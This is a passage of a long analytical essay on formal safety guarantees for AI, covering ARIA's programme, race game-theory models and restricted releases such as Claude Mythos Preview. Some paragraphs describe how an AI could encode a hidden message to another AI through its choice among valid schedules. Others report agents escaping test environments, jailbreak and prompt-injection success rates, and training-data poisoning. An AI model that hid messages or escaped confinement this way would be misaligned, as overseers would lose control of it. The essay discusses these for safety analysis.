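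The machine-learning group was to be a single non-profit with £18 million. According to the funding page of Ammann's programme, ARIA paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, who was then running the programme, thought he would probably have selected none of the teams, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

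ARIA later also cancelled the second round of trials in physical industries. It had wanted to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but according to Ammann's programme page, recent progress had falsified that hypothesis.

Funding for applications now goes mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks the output of each. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

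ARIA made these changes for reasons other than a failed proof, so the original idea remains largely untested. But its new targets are much closer to what seL4 and HACMS had already shown to be possible.

The early trials mostly did preparatory work. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes a study of medicine supply chains in which the start-up interviewed more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies. Its team turned supply-chain processes into mathematical models, generated synthetic data to test them, and found that much of the real decision logic, such as when someone may bend a rule, exists only in experts' heads. This makes a world model harder to write in practice, because a rule has to be written down before anyone can verify it. In June 2026, HASH's founders told ARIA (2026) that progress over the next year would mean moving from technical foundations to real-world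 applications.

Some industries do want guarantees. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, which describes another ARIA trial, says that the lack of safety guarantees has kept electricity companies from adopting AI to control small devices on the grid. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists a project to train neural networks with guaranteed accuracy for power systems. Both pages describe aims rather than results.

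### Modelling the world

Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical model, which never matches the world exactly. Carmakers use formal methods to check parts of self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. He considers biology far harder. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the whole body, perhaps for several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also have to measure the body first. When Google researchers mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

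Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, not the exact value, can still support a guarantee. For the virus, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If the virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 5,000 on their surface, there would be 150,000 pairs to model, each within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect anyone, and nobody would need to simulate the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they too have to enter cells.

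Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks biology is nowhere near ready for proofs of this kind. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that they would require quantum chemistry and "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and that the function of about 40% of RNA is unknown. Ammann admits that her full plan for screening DNA is too hard for current technology.

A vague model can also be too cautious to use. In the earlier grid example, the line could carry 100 megawatts and was carrying 80, and the engineers allowed for 8 more megawatts of demand. If they knew so little about their customers that they had to allow for 25, the worst case would be 105 megawatts even if the controller did nothing. The gatekeeper would then have to block every command that added power. One commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build cautious models that are still informative.

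Ammann proposes to handle the remaining errors by monitoring the system while it runs and handing over to a simpler backup if the measurements stop matching the model. The AI then needs only a proof, covering the next couple of steps, that the backup could still recover the situation. This answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would last for only short periods, but only where recovery is possible, as when an operator can switch a power station to manual control. It would not help with a virus that has already spread, because no backup can recall it.

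The critics' case is therefore well supported for biology, but Ammann is more convincing about electricity grids. She says herself that the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, and works badly where the outcome depends on what particular people do.

### Defining harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone would still have to decide what to forbid. Dickson uses misinformation as an example. A real photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with a false story, and a chatbot's developer can't know who will eventually read its answers. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist, objects that proving safety in an open environment would require knowing exactly how much one doesn't know, which he considers impossible.

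Ammann largely concedes the point about chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. For other uses, she would list the states that a particular system must not enter, such as an overloaded power line, rather than define harm in general. AI could help by searching for surprising cases that the list allows. Other people could also read the list and object to it, whereas it is hard to tell how written principles affect a model that a company has trained on them.

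A system could also obey its specification and still communicate something dangerous. Suppose a factory asks an AI for a production schedule, and 1,024 schedules would meet every requirement. By choosing one of them, the AI can convey ten bits of information. Over 100 schedules, it could send a hidden message of about 125 characters, perhaps to another AI. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline to answer.

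Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, though. The factory could ask for the cheapest schedule and add a rule for breaking ties, but it would then need a proof that no cheaper schedule exists, which may be much harder than finding a good schedule. Ammann would also accept a looser rule that limits how much information the AI's choice can carry.

Another commenter asks how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work an AI could do if restricted to tasks with provably correct and unique answers. The second question matters commercially because the leading AI companies mainly sell chat assistants and general-purpose agents.

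### Proofs for general systems

No verifier can, even in principle, correctly decide for every possible program whether it will ever behave in a particular way. But engineers can approve only the programs they can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are harmless. A gatekeeper has an easier task because it checks one proposed action at a time and doesn't need to examine the inner workings of the AI that proposed it.

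This is why Dalrymple and colleagues need a world model and a specification as well as a verifier. According to a comment under Dickson's post, he treats their proposal as an attempt to prove that a machine could never make any harmful DNA, when their example was a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Proving the narrower claim is much more realistic.

Ammann's proposal is also limited to systems that could not discover and exploit new physical principles, though they could help criminals cause large-scale harm or copy themselves out of a company's computers. If an AI knew more physics than its engineers, it could act through effects missing from their world model. The proposal therefore offers no guarantee for the most capable systems that people worry about.

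Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but doubts that anything short of superintelligence will help enough with models and specifications, and he thinks it would be too late by then. The results on verified code since he wrote mainly concern proofs, which he already considered promising. Ammann, like Dalrymple, expects AI to also help experts write the world model. But her 2026 thesis lists as open questions how far AI can speed up this work and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

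Users would also need to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. Someone talking to a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. These tools exist in some form, but she writes in her thesis that researchers still have to adapt them to AI.

### Narrow uses first

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software. But he thinks doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive, because customers could get a more useful product elsewhere. For example, a verified scheduling tool couldn't also write a sales letter.

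Ammann proposes beginning with narrow systems where a guarantee is worth paying for, and reusing the work. If a world model of the grid costs £50 million and ten controllers use it, each controller's share is only £5 million. The same tools could then produce verified systems for water supplies, railways and factories. No single system would be general, but together they might cover a large part of the economy. This argument is persuasive for infrastructure, where one company's model is useful to many others, but weaker for products that change every few months.

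Cybersecurity is the most promising place to start because most of what must be proved concerns software. Anthropic's models reportedly found a bug in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed since 2003, and a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a carefully audited operating system. Attackers and defenders can both use such models, but defenders also need time to install each fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Dalrymple's favourite candidate in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. One of the sceptical commenters on Ammann's post also thought this part of the plan was worth keeping.

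Verified software could also confine a very capable AI that nobody understands. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments several times in 2026. If engineers could prove that an environment can send data only to a short list of addresses, the guarantee would hold however clever the agent was, as long as the hardware behaved as modelled and the list was right. But a confined AI is much less useful, and a person who reads its answers may still carry out a harmful suggestion.

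### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a different kind of gatekeeper, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Ammann suggests that a similar system could collect hypotheses from the scientific literature and weigh them against one another, which might reduce the work of writing a world model by hand.

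The result would be an estimated probability instead of a proof. Suppose three theories could explain how a chemical plant will respond to a command:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.6%, and most of it comes from theory C. A more cautious gatekeeper uses the plausible theory with the highest chance of harm instead of the average. If it excludes theories with a probability below 5%, its estimate is 1%. Lowering that cut-off to 0.5% raises the estimate to 50%, and the gatekeeper blocks the command. The person who sets the cut-off therefore has a large influence on how safe and useful the system is.

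This method can account for uncertainty that a hand-written model might leave out, but it requires the true theory to be on the list. If the plant contains a chemical that none of the theories includes, the calculated limit is of little use. The AI must also compute the probabilities accurately, which is difficult with millions of theories instead of three. A system without goals can still contribute to harm if someone keeps asking it which action would best achieve a dangerous aim.

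### How much assurance present methods give

Most developers rely on training, testing and monitoring. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes how companies combine several safeguards in case one fails. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and watch how people use it. The benefit depends on how independently the safeguards fail. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get through when the failures are independent, but 10% get through when the same attacks get past all three.

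Attackers' success rate against leading models had been falling, but with ten attempts they could still get past the safeguards about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. In one study, volunteers and other outsiders found more than 60,000 successful prompt injection attacks, which feed a model text designed to override its instructions.

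Training a model can also have effects that its developers didn't intend. Researchers found that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave when given a particular prompt. In other experiments, models trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. A company that changes a model after testing it may therefore have to repeat tests that seem to have nothing to do with the change.

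At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out the models helping someone make a biological weapon. This was a sensible precaution, but Bengio and colleagues say it is often uncertain how well such measures work. OpenAI's decision a year later to keep its models off the live internet during training reflects a similar doubt.

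These methods have a large advantage over formal proofs because they work to some extent on the general-purpose systems that companies sell. Ammann wants to combine the two, using proofs for the software around an AI and for narrow, critical tasks, and training and monitoring for everything else. But filters and gatekeepers don't protect against someone who runs a model without them. Bengio and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

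## Would a guarantee make developers act more safely?

A developer that could obtain a guarantee would still have to choose to use it, even though building with guarantees takes longer and leaves out many profitable products. Dalrymple tried to work out when a developer would do so, using a game described in an appendix to his original ARIA thesis. In this game, guarantees don't force either side to be careful, but they can make care worthwhile for each side as long as the other is careful too.

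### ARIA's game

The game has two players, which could be companies or countries. On the guaranteed path, a player uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. On the mainstream path, it builds superhuman AI without those guarantees. A player that wins the race on the mainstream path without an accident gets 1. If either player causes an accident, both get 0.

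Dalrymple then makes these assumptions:

- The mainstream path has a 50% chance of ending in an accident, and the guaranteed path a 0.6% chance.
- If only one player takes the guaranteed path, it wins the race 5% of the time.
- A player that loses to a successful mainstream rival keeps a fraction β (beta) of what the winner gets, which he sets at 10%. A player that loses to a guaranteed system keeps at least 99%, because he expects the builders of such systems to share the benefits.
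- The guaranteed path keeps a fraction α (alpha) of the mainstream path's value.

Alpha depends on how long the guaranteed path takes. For the first T years it yields only a share a of what unconstrained AI would earn, and after that it yields the full amount. Later income counts for less, at a discount rate of 5.33% a year, which was the US federal funds rate when Dalrymple wrote. This gives

α = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − 1.0533^−T)

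If T is 10 years, the early period accounts for about 40% of all discounted future value. If a is 16.9%, the players give up 83.1% of that 40%, or about 34% of the total, so α is 66%. The main diagram in a later edition of the thesis shows an early share of 20%, which would make α 68%.

One player's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival takes the guaranteed path | Rival takes the mainstream path |
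|---|---|---|
| It takes the guaranteed path | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| It takes the mainstream path | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.28 is the average of winning (1) and losing (0.1), halved because of the accident risk. The 0.51 comes almost entirely from a 95% chance of winning and a 50% chance of surviving the result.

This is a stag hunt, so each player does best by doing what its rival does. Both get more if both are careful (0.66) than if neither is (0.28), but care has a higher expected payoff for a player only if it is more than about 57% confident that the other will be careful too.

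The thesis presents the programme as a way to move the world into this game. Its diagram shows the perception at the time as 30 years of research and an early share of 3%. Those values make α about 23%, so both players would rather race than be careful together. Dalrymple hoped to get the research time below 15 years and the early share above 5%. But with his other settings, mutual care is stable only if α is at least 51%, and exactly 15 years and 5% give an α of 49%. A programme that barely met both targets would therefore leave the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

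### A simplified version

A simplified example, which is not in the thesis, makes it easier to see what drives the result. Let α be 0.66 and β be 0.5. The guaranteed path never causes an accident, and a player that takes it alone always loses the race. If p is the chance of an accident on the mainstream path, the payoffs are:

| What a player and its rival do | Formula | p = 50% | p = 20% | p = 10% |
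|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the guaranteed path | α | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| It races, the rival is careful | 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Both race | (1 − p)(1 + β)/2 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| It is careful, the rival races | β(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

At 50%, the game is again a stag hunt. At 20%, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is now each player's better choice whatever the rival does. At 10%, both players are better off when both race than when both are careful, so they have no reason to agree to be careful.

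A player with a careful rival can stay careful and get α, or switch to the mainstream path and get 1 − p. Mutual care is therefore stable only if

α > 1 − p

The share of value that guarantees preserve, α, must exceed the mainstream path's chance of avoiding an accident. When α is 66%, the accident risk must be above 34%. Dalrymple's full model has almost the same threshold.

The parameter β doesn't appear in the condition, but it affects how much the players have to trust each other. In the 50% column, with β at 0.5, a player needs to be 44% confident that its rival will be careful. If β falls to 0.1, the player needs to be 58% confident, because being the only careful player becomes much worse.

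### How likely the players think an accident is

Dalrymple calls his 50% "minimally confident". If the true probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, a guess of 50% is wrong by at most 50 points, whereas a guess of 10% could be wrong by 90. So 50% is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing. But a company's decision depends on what its own managers believe, and they may think they know a good deal about the probability.

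The published figures are estimates, not measurements, and they fall on both sides of the 34% threshold. In the survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimates were 5% or 10%. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses 75% for a full-speed race, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and 25% as the lower case.

The condition also gives the longest time players would stay on the guaranteed path. With an early share of 16.9%, they would stay for up to 18 years if the mainstream risk is 50%, five years if it is 20%, and two and a half years if it is 10%. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple says a successful programme could make it stable to hold off on full superintelligence for about 12 years. He thinks nobody would give up 10% economic growth entirely, but that waiting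 becomes viable if guaranteed systems can cover even 15% of the economy.

A developer's patience matters as much as the accident risk. Dalrymple also tests a discount rate of 1%, which some economists recommend for the distant future. This raises α to 92% and makes mutual care stable at any accident risk above about 8%. A government might use such a low rate. A start-up whose investors want a return of 20% a year would have an α of only 30%, so it would stay careful only if it thought the accident risk was above 70%.

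The players also have to roughly agree on the risk. In the simplified example, suppose one player puts it at 50% and the other at 10%. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist expects this and races too, because its expected payoff is 0.375 from racing and 0.25 from being the only careful player. So one optimist is enough to start a race that the pessimist believes has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

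A guarantee does little to settle this disagreement, because it limits risk only on the guaranteed path and the players disagree about the mainstream path. Evidence that ordinary systems are dangerous could therefore do more to keep developers careful than a further improvement in the guarantee. Lowering the accident risk on the guaranteed path from 0.6% to zero would hardly change the payoffs.

### Unequal players and unequal shares

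The game also assumes that both players have an equal chance of winning a race. If one player instead has a 90% chance, then in the 20% column it expects 0.76 from a race and 0.66 from mutual care, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. Its weaker rival expects only 0.44 from a race and would be keen to sign. With a 50% accident risk, the stronger player would prefer mutual care too.

The weaker player can also be a problem. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate payoff and moved them ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Falling behind made people more likely to choose the unsafe option. A guarantee that slows down one developer could therefore make it more reckless later if it sees its rivals pulling ahead. The experiment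 is only moderate evidence for this, because a setback affected only the participant, whereas an accident in ARIA's game affects everyone.

The assumption about sharing is probably more important than the one about equality. Dalrymple assumes the loser on the guaranteed path keeps 99% of the winner's value. If the loser kept only 10%, as on the mainstream path, a player would expect 0.36 from mutual care and 0.48 from racing against a careful rival. The stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, even though the guarantees and accident risk hadn't changed. A mathematical proof can't commit the winner to sharing, so the players would also need a treaty or a contract.

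### Checking that the other side complies

Dalrymple refers to an "assurance dilemma", in which each side needs to know whether the others are following the same path. Proofs help because a rival can check them without trusting whoever wrote them. In his thesis, he asks for open-source tools, free of patent restrictions, so that developers can verify certificates from one another's systems. On the podcast, he describes sending an encrypted proof to five computing clusters around the world, each of which would check it with different software and then destroy it.

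But a certificate shows only that one system meets its specification, not that the company has no other system elsewhere. In ARIA's two-player game, a 57% chance that the rival is careful is enough. If a developer had five rivals, any one of which could spoil the agreement, it would need to be 89% confident in each of them to have the same 57% confidence in all five.

Inspection can help even where the accident risk is too low to keep the players careful. In the 20% column, a player that secretly races gets 0.80 if nobody notices. If the rival notices in time and races too, both get 0.60. A player gains on average from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 70%, so inspectors who catch cheating more often than that could make mutual care stable in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. In the 10% column, inspectors would make no difference, because the players prefer a race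 anyway.

The timing requirement is hard to meet. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. The agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that time runs out faster when the two countries are more alike. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can extend that time. As in ARIA's game, a race remains a stable outcome even when both countries would gain from restraint.

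The tools for such inspections are unfinished. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with limits on research. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how countries could show each other that their AI systems have certain properties as an open technical problem. It also notes that current training methods sometimes fail to make a model follow the rules written for it, so a country could honestly promise that its AI will respect other countries' sovereignty and be wrong.

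### Developers that refuse

If one developer ignores the guarantees, everyone else remains exposed to its accidents. Gan's model suggests that careful developers can do little to change this by example. When one of three AI companies in the model adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

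Dalrymple answers that guaranteed systems could build defences. On the podcast, he mentions software and hardware without exploitable bugs, and automated factories making monitors that check the air in every aeroplane for new pathogens. In his plan, such defences would eventually reduce the danger from "rogue AIs" to an acceptable level, after which developers could safely release superhuman agents.

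The idea is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology. A monitor can detect a new pathogen on a flight, but somebody still has to develop a treatment and get it to people. Defenders must also protect every important target, including those of organisations with no interest in the programme, while an attacker can choose one they missed.

The timing is also a problem. Dalrymple's median guess, which he describes as very uncertain, is that the world would have six or seven years between systems too dangerous to release and systems that nobody could contain. His example in the thesis takes ten years, so the defences would arrive too late to stop a developer that carries on at the default speed, unless it is well behind the others or they persuade it to slow down.

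Partial defences could also weaken the agreement. In the simplified example, suppose that careful players build defences that stop half of all accidents, including those a reckless rival causes. The mainstream risk falls from 50% to 25%. A player now expects 0.75 from racing against a careful rival, compared with 0.66 from staying careful, so the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Defences at this level make racing more attractive without making it safe. Defences that stopped 99% of accidents would solve the problem, because the mainstream path would then be nearly safe.

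Developers could instead offer the refuser something for complying. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an agreement in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The agreement can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something by breaking it. But when the prize for being first is high, it works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. Such an agreement would suit a government that wants medicines and cheap energy from AI better than one that wants to dominate its neighbours.

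### When safer technology invites more risk

Researchers use the term risk compensation for when people respond to a safer activity by taking more risks. A guarantee could have this effect. Suppose a new certificate cuts a grid controller's yearly chance of a serious failure from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and electricity companies then install 20 times as many controllers. The expected number of serious failures doubles. This may be acceptable because 20 times as many places get the benefits, but it is bad if companies take the extra risk only to stay ahead of one another.

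In the preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous overall. Two states, one of which starts ahead, compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait and learn. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and in the paper's low-enmity example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 0.3.

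Working through the paper's rules for this example gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the second state catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version, and both use the most powerful one if the second state catches up | 9% |
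| 16% | Both always use their most powerful version | 17% |

Reducing the technology's risk from 22% to 16% therefore more than quadruples the chance of disaster. Further improvements help once both states are using their most powerful versions, because neither has a riskier option left to switch to. But even at 5%, the lowest risk the example allows, the race ends in disaster about 5% of the time, which is still slightly more often than when the risk was 22%.

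Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe developed with two colleagues. In this model, competition can cancel out all the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but a net increase in danger requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely" in practice. This conclusion may be milder than that of *Safety Not Guaranteed* partly because a state in that paper can choose between only a few versions, so a small improvement can move it from waiting to taking the largest risk available. A company that can adjust its speed gradually would probably react less sharply.

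The web app's model also suggests that safety research helps most when companies are careless. A careless company already builds the most powerful system it can, so added safety can't lead it to build a more powerful one. A moderately careful company has been holding back, and a safety breakthrough gives it a reason to build something more powerful. This is uncomfortable for developers that consider themselves responsible, since they are the most likely to respond to a guarantee by going faster.

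Seatbelts and bicycle helmets are the usual examples of risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation says that it mostly reduces the benefits of such devices rather than eliminating them. That is mildly reassuring, but AI companies, unlike drivers, might be rewarded for finishing first.

Some models give the opposite result. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, faster safety research makes it easier for two companies to keep pace with that research, because they give up less growth. If safety research moves at 80% of the companies' top speed instead of 60%, profit-seeking companies slow down at a hazard rate of 4% a year instead of 8%. Safety research has this effect when it lets companies go nearly as fast as they want without leaving the safe region, but it encourages risk-taking when it only makes the unsafe region a little less dangerous.

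This distinction supports guarantees over partial safety measures, at least if developers need a guarantee to deploy. A company can use a safety improvement either to reduce danger or to build a more powerful system. A compulsory limit on the total probability of harm removes that choice, because the company must first show that a more powerful system stays below the same limit. The limit has to apply to the whole deployment, though, not to each copy of the grid controller.

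Audits do less without any limit. Gan applies his model to the White House accord, which doesn't restrict how fast companies develop AI. Even if a rule made every company raise its spending on safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk of catastrophe in his main scenario would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Putting the same limit on every company's research speed would lower the risk to about 4%, by stretching the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69. The exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight, because his starting figures are other people's judgements and he treats the danger as over once that period ends. His finding that the speed limit reduces risk more is more credible, because extra safety work leaves each company with just as much to gain from speed.

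### Certificates that promise too much

A guarantee can also do harm if it is wrong. In the first example, society should accept a risk of at most 0.2%. Suppose a developer presents a certificate that the risk is at most 0.1%, and the regulator approves the system. But there is a 2% chance that the certificate rests on a faulty world model, in which case the real risk is 20%. The average risk is then about 0.5%, more than twice what society should accept. The regulator might have refused if the developer had presented no certificate, or only a test result that everybody knew was weak.

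Rating agencies gave their highest grades to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and investors bought securities they would otherwise have avoided. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings, and AI developers that hire their own evaluators would create a similar conflict of interest. False confidence can arise even under a strict regulator, as when regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX despite a gap in its safety assessment.

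These cases show that a certificate's value depends on whether someone independent has looked for missing assumptions. They are poor arguments against certificates in general, since certified airliners are extremely safe.

The podcast's host worries that very few people will be able to do such checks, and that everyone else will have to trust them. Dalrymple replies that defining what you want is much easier than achieving it. He imagines large teams who each approve small parts of a specification, much as he says three people sign off every piece of code at a company such as Google or Amazon. If AI also searches for gaps, this should catch many ordinary omissions. It would be less likely to catch a mistake that the whole team shares with the AI helping it, and three reviewers who all rely on the same summary would be little better than one.

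A regulator can also reduce the danger by treating a certificate as evidence that may be wrong. In the example above, it could multiply out the 2% and refuse approval, or approve a smaller deployment in which a faulty model would cause less harm. Both options require developers to publish their assumptions, which they might resist if the world model contains commercial secrets.

### Who can afford a guarantee

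If guarantees are voluntary and expensive, only careful developers will pay for them. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious ones adopt it because of their leaders' values. The cautious companies could then lose revenue and investment to the reckless ones.

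If two developers are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and the careful one's system would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and the careless one's a 10% risk, the total risk is 6%. A perfect guarantee would remove the 2% risk. But if using it lowers the careful developer's chance of being first from 50% to 30%, the total risk rises to 7%, because the careless developer now wins 70% of the time. The guarantee lowers the total risk only if it reduces the careful developer's chance of winning by less than ten percentage points. A partial guarantee that causes little delay could therefore reduce the total risk more than a complete one that causes a long delay.

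Governments could subsidise the careful developer to make up for the delay. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that such subsidies don't reliably improve safety when the favoured developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors. In the example, the gap between 2% and 10% is large, so a subsidy would probably help. But a government would have to judge which companies are more careful, which is difficult because most of them claim to be.

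Making guarantees compulsory removes the careless developer's advantage but gives large companies an advantage over small ones. A guarantee that costs £200 million is 1% of yearly revenue for a company that earns £20 billion a year, and four years' revenue for a start-up that earns £50 million. The large company might even welcome the rule. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners under demanding certification rules, but designing an airliner costs so much that few other companies would try even without the rules, so we can't tell from this example how much certification adds to the barrier.

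Dalrymple's open tools, shared world models and an exemption for weaker systems would all lower the cost for newcomers. For the most powerful systems, £200 million would be very little compared with the cost of computing power. It would be a major expense for a start-up that wanted to sell a small medical model, and a badly drawn threshold for the exemption would hurt that kind of company most.

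## How much can be deployed before guarantees exist?

A developer without a guarantee can still deploy part of a system, or let some people use it before others. Consider again the hypothetical system that is worth £100 billion to the world and could cause a £50 trillion catastrophe. Suppose that releasing it to everyone adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, mostly because criminals could use it. The expected loss is £250 billion, which exceeds the benefit, so the developer should not release it to everyone. But releasing it only to 200 vetted laboratories might produce £40 billion of the benefit while adding only a 0.05% chance of catastrophe. The expected loss would then be £25 billion, which is less than the benefit, so the smaller release is worthwhile.

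The same test applies to each later expansion. Expanding deployment from the laboratories to the whole public would add £60 billion of benefit and £225 billion of expected loss.

Limiting access is one of several options between full release and none:

| Option | Benefit it keeps | Risk it removes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower uses | Most of the benefit in the permitted field | Harm from other uses | Misuse within the field |
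| Limited access | Whatever the chosen users produce | Most misuse by outsiders | Leaks |
| Staged release | Nearly all of it, but later | Faults that show up on a small scale | Sudden failures |
| Reduced capabilities | Most everyday uses | Harm from the withheld functions | Users who get around the block |
| Slower development | Existing systems, with later improvements | Some danger from training and internal use | Rivals that don't slow down |

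Staged release works best for faults that are common enough to notice. Suppose an AI medical assistant has a fault that harms one patient in 10,000, and its developer starts with ten hospitals that each treat 3,000 patients in three months. The fault would harm about three patients in that time, with a 95% chance of harming at least one. An immediate release to 1,000 such hospitals would harm about 300. But a staged release makes the other 990 hospitals wait for a tool that may help far more people than it harms.

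### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not offer to the public. The model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

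Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic says the model found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, though this is its own count and does not show how many were repaired. Each repair to a browser or operating system protects everyone who installs the update, so the model can benefit far more people than have access to it.

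The restriction failed almost immediately. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that a small group had been using the model without permission since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks.

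An Anthropic spokesperson said the breach stayed within a contractor's environment and affected none of Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. This is reassuring about the company's other data, but the programme was meant to control who could use the model, and it failed. A criminal gang with the same contacts might have gained access the same way.

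Giving more organisations access to the model gets more software repaired but also gives intruders more ways to reach it. If each of 50 organisations had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of this happening at least once in a given year would be about 40%. With 200 organisations, it would be about 87%.

Anthropic made the main decisions itself. In Persuasion (2026), Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology objects that one company built a dangerous model, chose who should help contain it, and only then told the public. She wants independent testers to examine such models before deployment, and she wants developers to be liable for foreseeable harm.

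A testing requirement alone would still let companies decide whether to release their models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff to evaluate every new model on time.

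### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave many more people access to GPT-6 Astra but withheld its most dangerous functions. It classed the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI opened the model to selected organisations on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

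At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked it from writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Only a small group of testers could use the full cyber functions. OpenAI planned to open these to more defenders later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

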